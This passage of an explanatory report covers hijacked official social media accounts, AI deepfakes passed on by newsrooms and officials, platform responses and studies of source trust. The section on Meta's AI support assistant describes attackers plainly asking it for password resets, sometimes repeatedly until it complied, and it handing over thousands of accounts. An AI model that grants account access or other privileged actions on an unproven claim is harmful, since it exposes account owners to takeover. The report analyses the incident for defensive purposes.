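It is uncertain who defaced the accounts. The posts favoured Iran, and Krebs on Security (2026) traced a video of the exploit to a Telegram account run by pro-Iran hackers. The hackers also used that account to boast of hijacking short Instagram usernames with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. Isaac and Tan describe a long-standing trade in such accounts, whose buyers include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives. An influence operation may therefore not need its own hackers if it can buy a stolen account from people who wanted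 only the money.

### Whether the assistant was tricked

Early coverage treated the Meta AI chatbot breach as a case of talking an AI into breaking its rules. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), experts classified it as prompt injection, in which text supplied by an attacker makes a language model depart from what its operator wants. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help and as open to persuasion as human support staff.

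Meta rejects that reading. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". In its letter to Nebraska, Meta attributes the bug to "a separate code path" and maintains that the tool "functioned as intended". The company had an interest in this version because its shares had fallen by more than 5% after the news, according to Reuters, and it had just launched AI customer-service agents for other businesses. But misleading a state attorney general in a formal letter would be risky.

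The published evidence mostly supports Meta on the narrow point. Comparing two email addresses is a job for ordinary software, which gives the same answer however the request is worded. If that comparison had worked, persuading the chatbot wouldn't have produced a reset link. Because it failed, attackers didn't need a clever prompt. The message reproduced in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* is a short, plain request whose only deception is the claim to own the account. FDD instead reports that attackers repeated the request until the assistant complied, which would mean that it sometimes refused and that persistence mattered. Both reports could be right if the assistant's answers varied between conversations, as language models' answers often do.

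Krebs on Security and 404 Media describe the assistant linking a new email address to the account, while Meta describes a link going to an address that was never on the account. The difference affects whether Meta's planned repair is enough. Meta promised to check the address against existing account information before any reset. If the assistant could also change that information for someone who hadn't proved they owned the account, the check would approve a thief's address because it would already be on file. The repair therefore needs to protect the stored address as well as the reset.

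Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters, "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls." This is the most convincing diagnosis because it holds whether attackers tricked the assistant or exploited broken code around it. Meta gave a publicly accessible assistant the ability to start password resets, and one missing check made every account without two-factor authentication vulnerable to takeover.

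Automation also affected the scale. A human agent might have questioned a request to revive a White House account after nine years, although human agents make bad mistakes too. An assistant that answers in seconds at any hour will repeat the same mistake as often as people ask. If 20,225 is the right total, the tool handed over an average of about 460 accounts a day, though the pace probably rose once instructions circulated at the end of May.

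Meta had already reported in March that, in early tests, an AI system prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, which looked harmless separately. In the following weeks, thousands of Instagram accounts went through resets and username changes. It isn't clear whether the system was running on Instagram by then. Even if it was, it might have missed the pattern, because the intruders appeared to be in familiar places and the resets came from Meta's own support tool.

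### What a second proof at login can stop

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password at login, such as a code sent by text message, a code from an app, or a passkey (a secret key stored on the user's device and unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN). This second proof limits the damage when an attacker gets through account recovery, provided that recovery can replace only the password.

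On Instagram, intruders could trigger password resets on accounts with multi-factor authentication but couldn't log in to them, according to a correction that Engadget published on 10 June. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers admitted their method failed against such accounts, and Meta said the same in its letter. The hackers wanted to advertise their success and Meta wanted to minimise its failure, so their agreement is good evidence. Krebs on Security adds that even a texted code, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them.

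A texted code would have given much less protection to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. On 9 January 2024, thieves used its X account to announce falsely that it had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. Investors were expecting the approval, which came a day later. The thieves had taken over the account with a SIM swap, a fraud in which a criminal gets a phone company to move someone's number to another phone. According to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*, a conspirator, Eric Council Jr., printed a forged identity card and used it to obtain the phone number linked to the account. Others then reset the account's password using the number. They would also have received any code texted to that number.

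The SEC's X account had no multi-factor authentication when it was hacked. The SEC (2024) explained that X's support staff had disabled it in July 2023, at the agency's request, because employees were having trouble getting into the account. It stayed off until after the hack, about six months later. The request came after X had made codes by text message a paid feature, according to Axios' *SEC says "SIM swap" attack behind recent social media hack* (2024). Disabling the protection was a kind of account recovery, because X restored the employees' access by no longer requiring a second proof of identity.

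X and the SEC each said the breach of the SEC's account began outside their own systems. Scripps News' *X says hacker used third party to gain access* reported that X's preliminary investigation found the intruder had not broken into its systems and had obtained the phone number through a third party. The SEC stressed that the intruder gained access to the number through the phone company, not through the agency's systems. Both statements are accurate, but X allowed anyone who controlled the phone number to reset the SEC's password, and the SEC had left its account without two-factor authentication.

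According to the SEC's timeline, the false post went out at 4:11 pm. SEC staff denied it at 4:26 pm from the account of the chair, Gary Gensler, and at 4:42 pm on the stolen account itself. The false post drew more than 35,000 likes and 26,000 reposts in 18 minutes, according to Scripps News. The Department of Justice says bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. A trader who checked the SEC's website before buying would have found no approval. The agency pointed out that it always publishes official decisions there first and uses social media only to amplify them.

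Gensler's account was a useful second route because the thieves had only one phone number. If they had got inside X, they would have had both accounts and could have reached every other account on the platform. Something close to this happened to Twitter on 15 July 2020, when hackers phoned employees, posed as the company's IT department and got four of them to hand over their login details, according to JD Supra's summary of findings by New York's financial regulator. The regulator, which released its report that October (Cooley, 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*), also faulted Twitter for failing to adjust to the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic, when a call from a stranger in IT was less surprising.

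The hackers then used the accounts of people such as Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Elon Musk to advertise a cryptocurrency scam. It brought in more than $118,000 in bitcoin, according to ITPro's *New York finance watchdog says Twitter hack proves social media should be*. Careful handling of passwords and phones couldn't protect the owners from someone with a Twitter employee's powers. Every badge on a platform depends on staff access being secure, because an intruder who has that access can make many verified accounts back the same claim. The 2020 hackers wanted money, but New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, warned in a statement the next day that foreign actors could use the same kind of breach to spread disinformation (WLEA, *Governor Cuomo Orders State Investigation Into The Hacking Of Twitter*, 2020).

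Two-factor authentication does not always prevent an account takeover. In April 2025, intruders used Czech prime minister Petr Fiala's X account, which had more than 366,000 followers, to allege that Russian forces had attacked Czech soldiers near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Another post announced sanctions in response to American tariffs. Fiala confirmed that the intruders had got in despite "thorough security measures, including two-factor authentication", according to The Record's *Czech prime minister says his X account was hacked 'from abroad'*.

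Similar posts appeared on the account of Spolu, the political alliance to which Fiala's party belongs, and this is the best clue to how the attackers got in. Petr Letocha, a member of the Czech parliament's security committee, suggested that the breach might have involved someone with administrative access to both accounts. In that case, stealing one staff member's device or active login would have given the attackers access to both without having to pass the second proof of identity again. A fault in X's recovery process could also have given them access to both. Fiala said the hack came from abroad, but police were still investigating, and The Record reports no finding on who did it or how.

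### Takeovers with video

Thieves haven't needed much synthetic content to exploit official accounts. The SEC post was plain text. Fiala's two false posts each advertised a live video that was only a still image with no sound, which may have made careful readers suspicious. A realistic clip would have removed that clue.

In June 2026, a false post on the Sacramento Fire Department's X account announced a "mass casualty incident" near Levi's Stadium, with a suspected link to terrorism. It appeared at 11:36 am on the day Paraguay and Australia were to play a World Cup match there, and said organisers had moved the match to Los Angeles. The post included a 42-second video of firefighters hosing down burning buildings, according to Malhotra (2026), in *Hackers hijack Calif. FD's X account with fake terror attack post*. Nobody has established whether the video was AI-generated, and footage of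 a real fire elsewhere would have worked equally well.

The fire department was a shrewd choice of channel because people expect firefighters to report fires before newspapers do. The story's weakness was that Levi's Stadium is in Santa Clara, roughly 90 miles from Sacramento. The hackers explained the distance by writing that Sacramento crews were helping several other agencies at the scene. A reader would have had to check with Santa Clara's own services to verify the story. The post was visible for only several seconds, so very few people had the chance to believe it.

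According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, a user in Pakistan hacked 31 X accounts in March 2026 and used them to spread AI-generated videos of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. The videos promoted Iran's side. The evidence is thin. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD doesn't endorse it as an official view. The entry doesn't identify the accounts' owners. They may have been private individuals with modest followings, in which case the hacker gained accounts with a history and some followers but not the authority of an institution.

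### How platforms respond to a stolen account

After a takeover, a platform can delete the false post, remove the attacker's access, return the account to its owner and penalise whoever misused it. These steps take very different amounts of time, and the record is incomplete for most cases.

| Account | What the thief got past | Second proof at login | False content visible | First warning from the owner |
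|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, January 2024 | Phone company's identity check, then X's password reset | Switched off since July 2023 | About 18 minutes | After 15 minutes, from the chair's account |
| Czech prime minister, April 2025 | Unknown | On | "Briefly" for the tariff post; no time for the other | No time given |
| Space Force's Bentivegna, May 2026 | Meta's recovery tool | Off, by Meta's account of the flaw | Undisclosed | The same night, on Facebook |
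| Sacramento Fire Department, June 2026 | Unknown | Unreported | Several seconds | The same day |
| 31 X accounts, March 2026 | Unknown | Unreported | Unreported | None reported |

The fastest removal may have been automatic. Captain Justin Sylvia, the Sacramento department's spokesperson, told Malhotra that staff tried to delete the post almost at once and found it was already gone. Sylvia guessed that X had removed it, but the hackers could have deleted it. Removing the post didn't fix the weakness that let the hackers in. This was the department's second hack in two months, and the only fix it announced was a new password. A new password is enough if the hackers had learned the old one, but not if they got in through account recovery, a stolen phone number or a colleague's device.

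Deleting a post also doesn't shut out the person who wrote it. The SEC believed that the intruder's access ended between 4:40 pm and 5:30 pm, so its denial at 4:42 pm may have gone out while the intruder could still post. The Polish Press Agency had run into the same problem when its false dispatch reappeared 20 minutes after the original. For some minutes, the SEC's followers could have seen the SEC and the intruder contradict each other under one name, and they would have had to look elsewhere to tell which was which.

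Meta dealt with this more thoroughly after the Instagram breach. By its own account, it disabled the recovery tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the flawed process. It then put all potentially affected accounts behind a compulsory security check, so nobody could keep using them without proving their identity again. Owners had to reset their passwords through channels that Meta had already verified. These measures lock out the thief immediately, but also briefly lock out the owner, who has to go through recovery again.

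How easily owners recovered their accounts depended on who they were. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that she got her account back in about five to ten minutes. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human being. Wong's experience was probably better than most people's, and neither report measures a typical wait. According to the Maine filing, Meta notified consumers on 19 June, 19 days after it found the breach. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports that some users had received password reset notices in the first days of June and relays claims that hacks were continuing then. FDD notes that users reported further attempts after Meta had declared the problem solved, although those attempts may not have succeeded.

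Meta was less willing to restrict its other AI support tools. Internal documents quoted by Isaac and Tan show that it decided "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. That fits the company's view that a single faulty check was to blame. FDD proposes going much further, with multi-factor authentication on by default, human review of unusual requests, and a ban on AI systems changing sensitive account data unless the user is already logged in. The last rule would have prevented the breach, but it would also take AI out of account recovery, since nobody who needs recovery is logged in. Locked-out users would again depend on the slow support that Meta was trying to replace.

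A less disruptive safeguard would be to hide an account's badge for a day or two whenever someone resets the password and changes the contact details together, so followers could see that the platform was unsure who controlled the account. Rightful owners would also lose the badge for that time, but most could keep posting. The hard case is an agency that has just recovered its account during an emergency and would have to post without its badge.

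X pays some users a share of its advertising income, and in March 2026 it reportedly began suspending those payments for accounts that posted AI-generated war videos without labelling them. This could deter people who post fabricated combat footage from their own accounts to earn money, but it is poorly suited to stolen accounts. The penalty would fall on the victim unless X first worked out that a thief had been posting, and a thief who wanted to spread propaganda would lose nothing.

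Twitter took the most drastic step during the breach of July 2020. As the hackers moved from one famous account to another, the company temporarily stopped many verified accounts from posting. This was reasonable, because Twitter didn't yet know which accounts the hackers controlled and couldn't use the verification badge to identify them. But the freeze also silenced many genuine official accounts. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service were reportedly unable to post severe weather warnings while it lasted. Exempting emergency services would have left open the accounts on which a false alarm could do the most harm.

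## Real outlets and officials passing on synthetic content

Editorial staff can avoid publishing a fabrication by checking where a clip came from before it goes out. Strong passwords don't prevent this kind of error. Several Indian newsrooms failed to make this check on the night of 8 May 2025, as did Pakistan's foreign minister a week later.

India and Pakistan were fighting at the time. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement, and on 7 May India began missile strikes that it called Operation Sindoor. A ceasefire stopped the fighting on 10 May.

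### From a post on X to the news

On 8 May, a 97-second video spread on X and WhatsApp. It appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, head of the Pakistani military's media office (ISPR), at a press conference. In a mixture of English and Urdu, he seemed to say, "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty," referring to a fighter that Pakistan developed with China. Chaudhry had made no such admission. At his real briefing that day, he announced that Pakistan had shot down 25 Israeli-made drones, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*.

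Two oddities in the script might have alerted an editor who knew the conflict. The general seems to use "Operation Sindoor", India's name for the attack on his own country. He also mentions a "Pahalgam axis", although Pahalgam was the scene of the April killings, not a front in the fighting.

Some outlets took the video straight from social media. Editorji's *Pakistan accepts losing two of their J-17 fighter jets* embeds a "Big Breaking" X post and reports the admission as fact. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found that News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the clip and that the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal had published stories about the supposed admission. Pratidin Time, a regional outlet, also reported it as fact. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington,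 lists the channel Sudarshan News and the journalist Harsh Vardhan Tripathi among those who shared the video.

Jency Jacob, managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM and a former television journalist, offers part of the explanation in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. Jacob says news desk editors used to vet a story before it reached the anchor, but many anchors now read out what arrives on their own phones. Jacob also suspected that the channels were unhappy with how little the government was telling them while a huge audience waited for news.

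The newsrooms probably believed the video, but some of the people who spread it may not have cared whether it was true. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist outlet with more than 460,000 followers on X, shared the video on YouTube. According to Khan, Raj and Khan, the outlet also told its followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." A newsroom's honest mistake can therefore help a bad-faith campaign succeed.

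### How fact-checkers exposed the clip

Readers sent the video to BOOM's tipline to ask whether it was genuine. BOOM answered in Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, published at 1:15 pm on 9 May, after the story had run overnight.

Fact-checkers at Alt News first ran still frames from the viral clip through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of an image, and found a press conference that Chaudhry had given on 27 December 2024. The full recording was on ISPR's YouTube channel. An audience shot in the clip closely matched the recording, showing the same journalists in the same clothes and seats.

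A detection tool rated the video's audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and its pictures only 3%. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told BOOM that the voice was AI-generated and that the mouth movements didn't match it properly. He concluded that someone had altered real footage to fit the fake voice. A newsroom that had tested only the pictures would have cleared the video.

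Alt News noticed poor lip-syncing in the fake, but Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, called it nearly perfect (Hogan, 2025, *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions*). Dad recognized the fake by its Urdu, including words that Indian speakers typically mispronounce. Staff at a Bengali-language channel could easily have missed these clues.

Fact-checkers also disagreed about the source of the footage. The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* matches the frames to Chaudhry's briefing of 8 May, and The Express Tribune says the clip spliced real footage from that day with fabricated material. The December match is better supported because it is based on a row of identifiable people, but different versions of the clip may have been circulating. All the fact-checkers agreed that Chaudhry never spoke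 the words.

The simplest check, which needed no forensic tools, was to look for the supposed press conference on Pakistan's news channels and its state broadcaster, PTV. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani site, did this and found that none had shown it. All of them would have covered a military spokesman admitting losses in the middle of a war.

That check was harder to make from India, where the government had blocked 17 Pakistani YouTube channels in April, including those of Dawn News and Samaa TV, and had ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts once the missile strikes began. The Quint's fact-checkers traced the video's origin using a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Governments block enemy media to keep out propaganda, but these blocks also made it harder to expose a fake video that made India look good.

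The fact-checkers had shown that the admission was fake, but not whether Pakistan had lost any aircraft. Chatterjee noted that there was still no official confirmation of the losses.

### Circular confirmation

Circular confirmation occurs when outlets and officials cite one another for a claim they all took from the same source. Each new report looks like further evidence even though it adds none.

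Firstpost's *Speculations rife over whether India downed Pakistan's JF-17* (2025), published at 10:37 pm on 8 May, quotes the "We regret to confirm" sentence and credits the Times of India, which had taken it from the clip. Firstpost was more careful than most, since its headline presented the downing as speculation and the story included a flat denial by Pakistan's information minister. But a reader would have weighed that denial against what looked like a quotation obtained by a major newspaper.

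Three other outlets did not say that the claim came from a video on social media. Pratidin Time and Editorji attributed the same sentence, word for word, directly to Chaudhry. Kerala Kaumudi's *Pakistan admits loss of fighter jets sent to attack India* (2025), posted at 2:19 am, carries an Islamabad dateline, as though the newspaper had a reporter there. A reader who found all four stories would have counted four newsrooms reporting the claim.

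Reporters at the same press conference should quote the same words, so identical wording is normally reassuring. But they would also choose different passages, film from different angles and record the questions. The clip was the only evidence of the admission in these stories, which is probably the best sign an ordinary reader has of circular confirmation.

*The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025) describes a loop between social media and broadcast news. A journalist sees a viral post and puts it on air, and users then share the broadcast on the platform where the post began. The claim now has a newsroom's authority, so people who doubted the original post may accept it.

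Officials can also spread false claims, as they did when a rumour circulated that the Indian navy had destroyed the port of Karachi. The pictures used to support it were old, not AI-made, and included images of a 2023 naval drill and a plane crash in Philadelphia. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, identified at least ten Indian news channels that reported the attack based on social media posts. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, also shared the claim. On 9 May, the port's own X account announced "heavy damage following a strike by India", a post the port blamed on a hack.

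If the port's account was taken over, as the port said, the takeover gave official confirmation to a story the channels were already running. A sceptical viewer who checked the port's account would have found the same false story there.

It isn't always possible to find where circular reporting began. Several Indian outlets falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest after a coup. The Washington Post traced the rumour in one newsroom to a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, India's public broadcaster. Prasar Bharati said it investigated and found that it had never sent such a message, according to Storyboard18.

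### The foreign minister and the front page

On 15 May, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a fake article in the Senate to praise the country's air force. "I am not saying this, The Telegraph has written," he told the senators, citing a headline that called the force "the undisputed king of the skies". A parliamentary YouTube channel carried the speech live, according to *Pakistan's Deputy PM Quotes Fake Article To Hail PAF* (Das, 2025). Alt News reported that the senators applauded.

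The headline came from an image of a Daily Telegraph front page dated 10 May, which was probably AI-generated. It had garbled sentences, the misspelling "Aur Force" and a wrong web address. Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* adds that the cover price was wrong and that the real 10 May edition, which anyone can look up, contains no such article. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* reports that the Telegraph said the headline wasn't in its archives.

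This case combines impersonation with relay by a real official. The front page was a fake of a trusted newspaper's, and a reader could have exposed it by opening the real one. But people who heard Dar's speech had a foreign minister's word for what the newspaper had printed, and they never saw the misspellings. Because he presented the Telegraph as an independent source, the error was worse than a boast in his own name would have been.

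India's government fact-check unit accused Pakistan of having "intentionally lent official weight" to a fake. There is no evidence that Dar knew. Citing a source that anyone could check would have been a silly risk for a minister who wanted to deceive, and it is more likely that a hurried aide copied a viral image. Pakistani journalists at Geo and the newspaper Dawn were among those who corrected him. Geo's article, published the following month, doesn't mention any retraction by Dar.

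### Deletions in place of corrections

The Polish Press Agency cancelled its false dispatch on the same wire that had carried it, so every subscriber saw the cancellation. This was more useful than what most of the Indian outlets did.

| Outlet | What it published | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| News18 Bangla | Part of the clip, on air | Took the video down |
| Times of India | Report of the admission | Rewrote the headline and text |
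| The Statesman | Report of the admission | Removed it; the link leads to the homepage |
| Free Press Journal | Report with the clip | Removed it |
| Firstpost | The quotation, credited to the Times of India | Carried Pakistan's denial from the start |
| Kerala Kaumudi | The admission as fact | Unchanged on 10 July 2025 |
| Pratidin Time | The admission as fact | Left it online with no correction |
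| Editorji | The admission as fact, with an X post | Unchanged in December 2025 |

Deleting a story stops new readers from seeing it, but doesn't tell earlier readers that it was false. It also makes circular confirmation harder to trace. Anyone who now follows Firstpost's credit to the Times of India will find a different story, although the old headline survives in the page's web address. Alt News could reconstruct what happened only because archived copies existed. The Reuters Institute also found "very little apology or retraction" from television channels for their false claims that week.

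The legal consequences mostly concerned errors other than airing synthetic content. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* describes a court in Jammu and Kashmir that ordered police to open a case against News18 and Zee News for calling a seminary teacher a terrorist after he was killed by shelling. His family could complain and sue for damages, whereas a made-up admission by an enemy general harms the audience, and no individual viewer has much of a claim.

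In February 2026, the standards body for India's news broadcasters fined Zee News 100,000 rupees, just over $1,000, for an unrelated false report based on a viral video. It also issued six rules, which Alt News reproduces. Broadcasters must verify all social media material before using it and, "as far as feasible", check whether it is AI-generated. Telling viewers that a video is unverified no longer excuses showing it. The rules would have covered the Chaudhry clip, but a fine of that size is unlikely to deter a national channel during a war.

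### An altered photograph from the White House

When a channel's owner creates the falsehood, nobody has to deceive an editor. On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors was apparently a local official of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest on X showing Armstrong with a neutral expression. About 30 minutes later, the White House posted an altered version with tears running down her face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

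NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the picture had no visible watermark or other sign of editing, and that the change was apparent only next to the earlier version. Farid told CBS News that the White House had probably used AI, though it wasn't clear how. Others later looked for hidden watermarks in the file.

The alteration was therefore exposed largely by luck, because two parts of the same government had published different versions of one photograph. If Noem had posted nothing, or had waited for the White House's version, Armstrong's lawyer would have been contradicting what looked like an official record of her arrest. Asking the White House wouldn't have helped either. When CBS News asked whether it had altered the photograph, the press office sent a link to a post by its spokesman Kaelan Dorr, which read in part, "Enforcement of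 the law will continue. The memes will continue."

The White House didn't deny the alteration, so the dispute is over whether it presented the picture as real.

### The satire defence

By "meme", Dorr meant a joke image that people share online, and the White House has posted many made with AI. Two days before the arrest, Trump shared an AI-generated image of himself holding an American flag in Greenland beside Vance and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Few people would have mistaken it for news. Political cartoonists have long drawn their opponents weeping, and requiring a warning on every such image would spoil legitimate jokes and give platforms a say over political ridicule.

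The Republican communications consultant Zach Henry says in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) that people who spend their lives online would instantly recognise the Armstrong picture as a meme. Regular followers of the account may well have done so.

But Henry also says that grandparents might not understand the meme and, because it looks real, would ask their children or grandchildren about it. Henry thinks a fierce reaction helps a post spread. On this account, the picture works partly because some viewers take it for a photograph. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the picture's purpose was "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons.

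The satire defence is weak here because the picture was a real news photograph with one detail changed, without the obvious exaggeration of a cartoon. The White House called it a meme only after people had noticed the change. Any joke also depended on a false claim about how a real woman had behaved while she faced criminal charges. Her lawyer said it could prejudice potential jurors.

The defence also creates a problem for the White House, because a press office that mixes jokes with realistic edits has to vouch for its genuine photographs individually. When NOTUS asked how widely the White House used such technology, a spokesperson had to assure the outlet that pictures of ICE detainees Trump had recently shown to reporters were not digitally altered.

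Two other videos from 2026 test the defence in different ways. The evidence for both is thin because it comes from AI-written summaries in the OECD's incident database. One summary, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Brady Tkachuk Causes Controversy*, describes a White House TikTok video in which the American hockey player appears to insult Canadians after the Olympic final. Tkachuk publicly denied saying it. Fans might have expected a joke from that account, but a lifelike fake of a real person's speech needs some signal that it is fake.

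The OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* describes an AI-generated video, published by Trump, of an American strike on an Iranian oil export hub. No authority had confirmed any attack. The entry treats the video as a political threat, which would make it neither a joke nor a report. Trump had used his own social media account to announce real strikes on Iran in June 2025, so an oil trader or an Iranian officer had good reason to take his video of an attack seriously.

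### How platforms treat officials' own posts

X bans manipulated media that could cause "widespread confusion on public issues", as ISD quotes the rule. In practice it relies heavily on Community Notes, short corrections written by volunteers. X shows a note to everyone only when contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. This stops one political camp from annotating the other's posts at will, but it also means notes on the most divisive subjects appear late or not at all.

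The notes performed unevenly in May 2025. Khan, Raj and Khan found them on only 73 of 437 misleading X posts, or about 17%. They had used fact-checkers' reports to choose their search terms, so their sample probably leans towards claims that had already been corrected. ISD found no note on the two most viewed copies of the Chaudhry deepfake, which had about 825,000 and 365,000 views. A fake video of Trump threatening Pakistan got one within a day, and X tagged every identical copy as manipulated media. ISD suggests that the Chaudhry fake was harder to confirm because Chaudhry was less famous.

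On 8 May, an official Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III. The post drew 2.4 million views. A note appeared on it more than 20 hours later, when most of the people who would see the post probably already had.

Some platforms have given politicians special treatment. Meta has long barred its outside fact-checkers from rating what politicians say in their own posts, arguing that voters should judge it for themselves. Twitter announced in 2019 that it might leave up posts by prominent officials that broke its rules, behind a warning notice, because the public had an interest in seeing them. That interest is a good argument against deleting posts but not against labelling them, since labelled posts stay up. In June 2020, Twitter labelled a doctored video posted by Trump as manipulated media.

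The Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has repeatedly criticized Meta's rules. In February 2024, in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden, it called Meta's manipulated-media policy incoherent. Its ruling of 17 September 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, concerned a Facebook user who had posted a realistic deepfake of a Scottish councillor. The councillor reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. Meta then decided that the video needed neither removal nor an AI label.

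The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. A majority said that, without the hate speech, the video should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. The majority also found Meta's labelling rules inadequate. One minority preferred a milder label. Another minority thought removal was justified, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

The ruling concerned an ordinary user's post, so it doesn't directly settle what Meta should do when a government publishes the fake. The majority's reasoning about labels would fit the Armstrong photograph quite well. The majority also called for heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, but those would be much harder to apply because Meta would have to restrict a government's account.

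### How picture agencies downgrade a supplier

News agencies distribute many photographs that they didn't take, including portraits and official pictures from palaces, ministries and companies. Clients rely on the agencies to have checked these handouts. When an agency finds a problem, it sends clients a "kill notice", an instruction to stop using the picture and remove it.

On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children, the first official picture of her since her surgery that January. Within hours, the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse (AFP), Reuters and Getty Images withdrew it because details such as Princess Charlotte's sleeve didn't line up. PA, Britain's national agency, asked the palace for an explanation and withdrew the picture the next day when it got none. Catherine apologised and said that, like many amateur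 photographers, she sometimes experimented with editing. There was no sign of generative AI, and the palace didn't release the original.

After AFP withdrew the picture, Phil Chetwynd, its global news director, told BBC radio that the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. He compared the case with earlier withdrawals of pictures from North Korean and Iranian state agencies. Once a supplier has been downgraded in this way, editors can inspect each picture it sends closely, ask for the original file or refuse the handout.

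The palace's edits were far less misleading than the White House's, yet the palace suffered the heavier penalty. The agencies prohibit altering what a news photograph shows, so they didn't need to decide whether Catherine had meant to deceive or whether the result was harmful. The Armstrong picture would clearly break the same rule, and calling it a meme would be no defence. Platforms have a harder task because they can't reasonably ban all altered images when their users routinely post jokes and edited pictures.

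A news agency's penalty works only on a supplier that needs the agency. The palace did, because it wanted its family portrait in the world's newspapers, but the White House can publish directly to millions of followers. Its badge on X shows only who holds the account, so an altered photograph gives X no reason to remove the badge.

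## How audiences respond to false messages from sources they trust

Most readers can't request the original file of a suspect photo, as a picture agency can. They have to judge a message by its content, its source and perhaps other people's reactions. Researchers measure the source's effect by showing people the same claim with and without a trusted name attached.

### How much a trusted name adds

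*Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether BBC News branding affects how accurate people think a message is. In May and June 2023, 2,580 British WhatsApp users each saw a mock-up of a forwarded message about climate change or voter identification. Some messages were true and some were false, such as a claim that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century. The researchers added the BBC News logo and web address to some messages at random. Participants then rated the message's accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with 2 meaning they weren't sure.

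The BBC label raised the average rating from 1.75 to 1.95, a small effect that explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Whether a message was true made slightly less difference, with true messages averaging 1.93 and false ones 1.77. False messages with the label averaged 1.89, about the same as true messages without it (1.84). People who saw the label were also less inclined than those who didn't to ask the sender for more information, but about equally inclined to search online.

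The experiment simulated impersonation rather than a takeover, because the BBC had not published the false messages and no one could have confirmed them on its website.

In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) found a similarly small effect in a much larger sample of 10,541 participants. Participants rated misleading headlines as slightly more reliable when the headlines carried the name of a real American news outlet. The average ratings differed by 0.15 standard deviations (d = 0.15); the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. An outlet on the reader's own political side raised belief a little compared with no source, while an outlet on the other side made no difference.

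In another of their experiments, the source effect was about ten times as large (d = 1.55). The 790 American participants read headlines from invented outlets, which the researchers described as either high or low in credibility. This experiment compared a good outlet with a bad one, rather than a named outlet with none, and participants knew almost nothing about the source beyond its description. Readers outside the laboratory have no such agreed rating. Political agreement made a significant difference only when the outlet was described as credible. An attacker who seizes a partisan channel will therefore probably gain little extra belief from the other side, whereas a national newswire or emergency service offers a broader audience.

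*Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* offers a good explanation for why naming a real outlet usually has little effect on belief. In two experiments with 562 and 1,845 Americans, making a headline's publisher more visible didn't change how accurate people thought the headline was. Trusted outlets mostly publish headlines that already sound plausible, so their names add little. In another experiment with 2,007 people, a trusted publisher's name raised belief only in implausible headlines, and a distrusted publisher's name lowered belief only in plausible ones.

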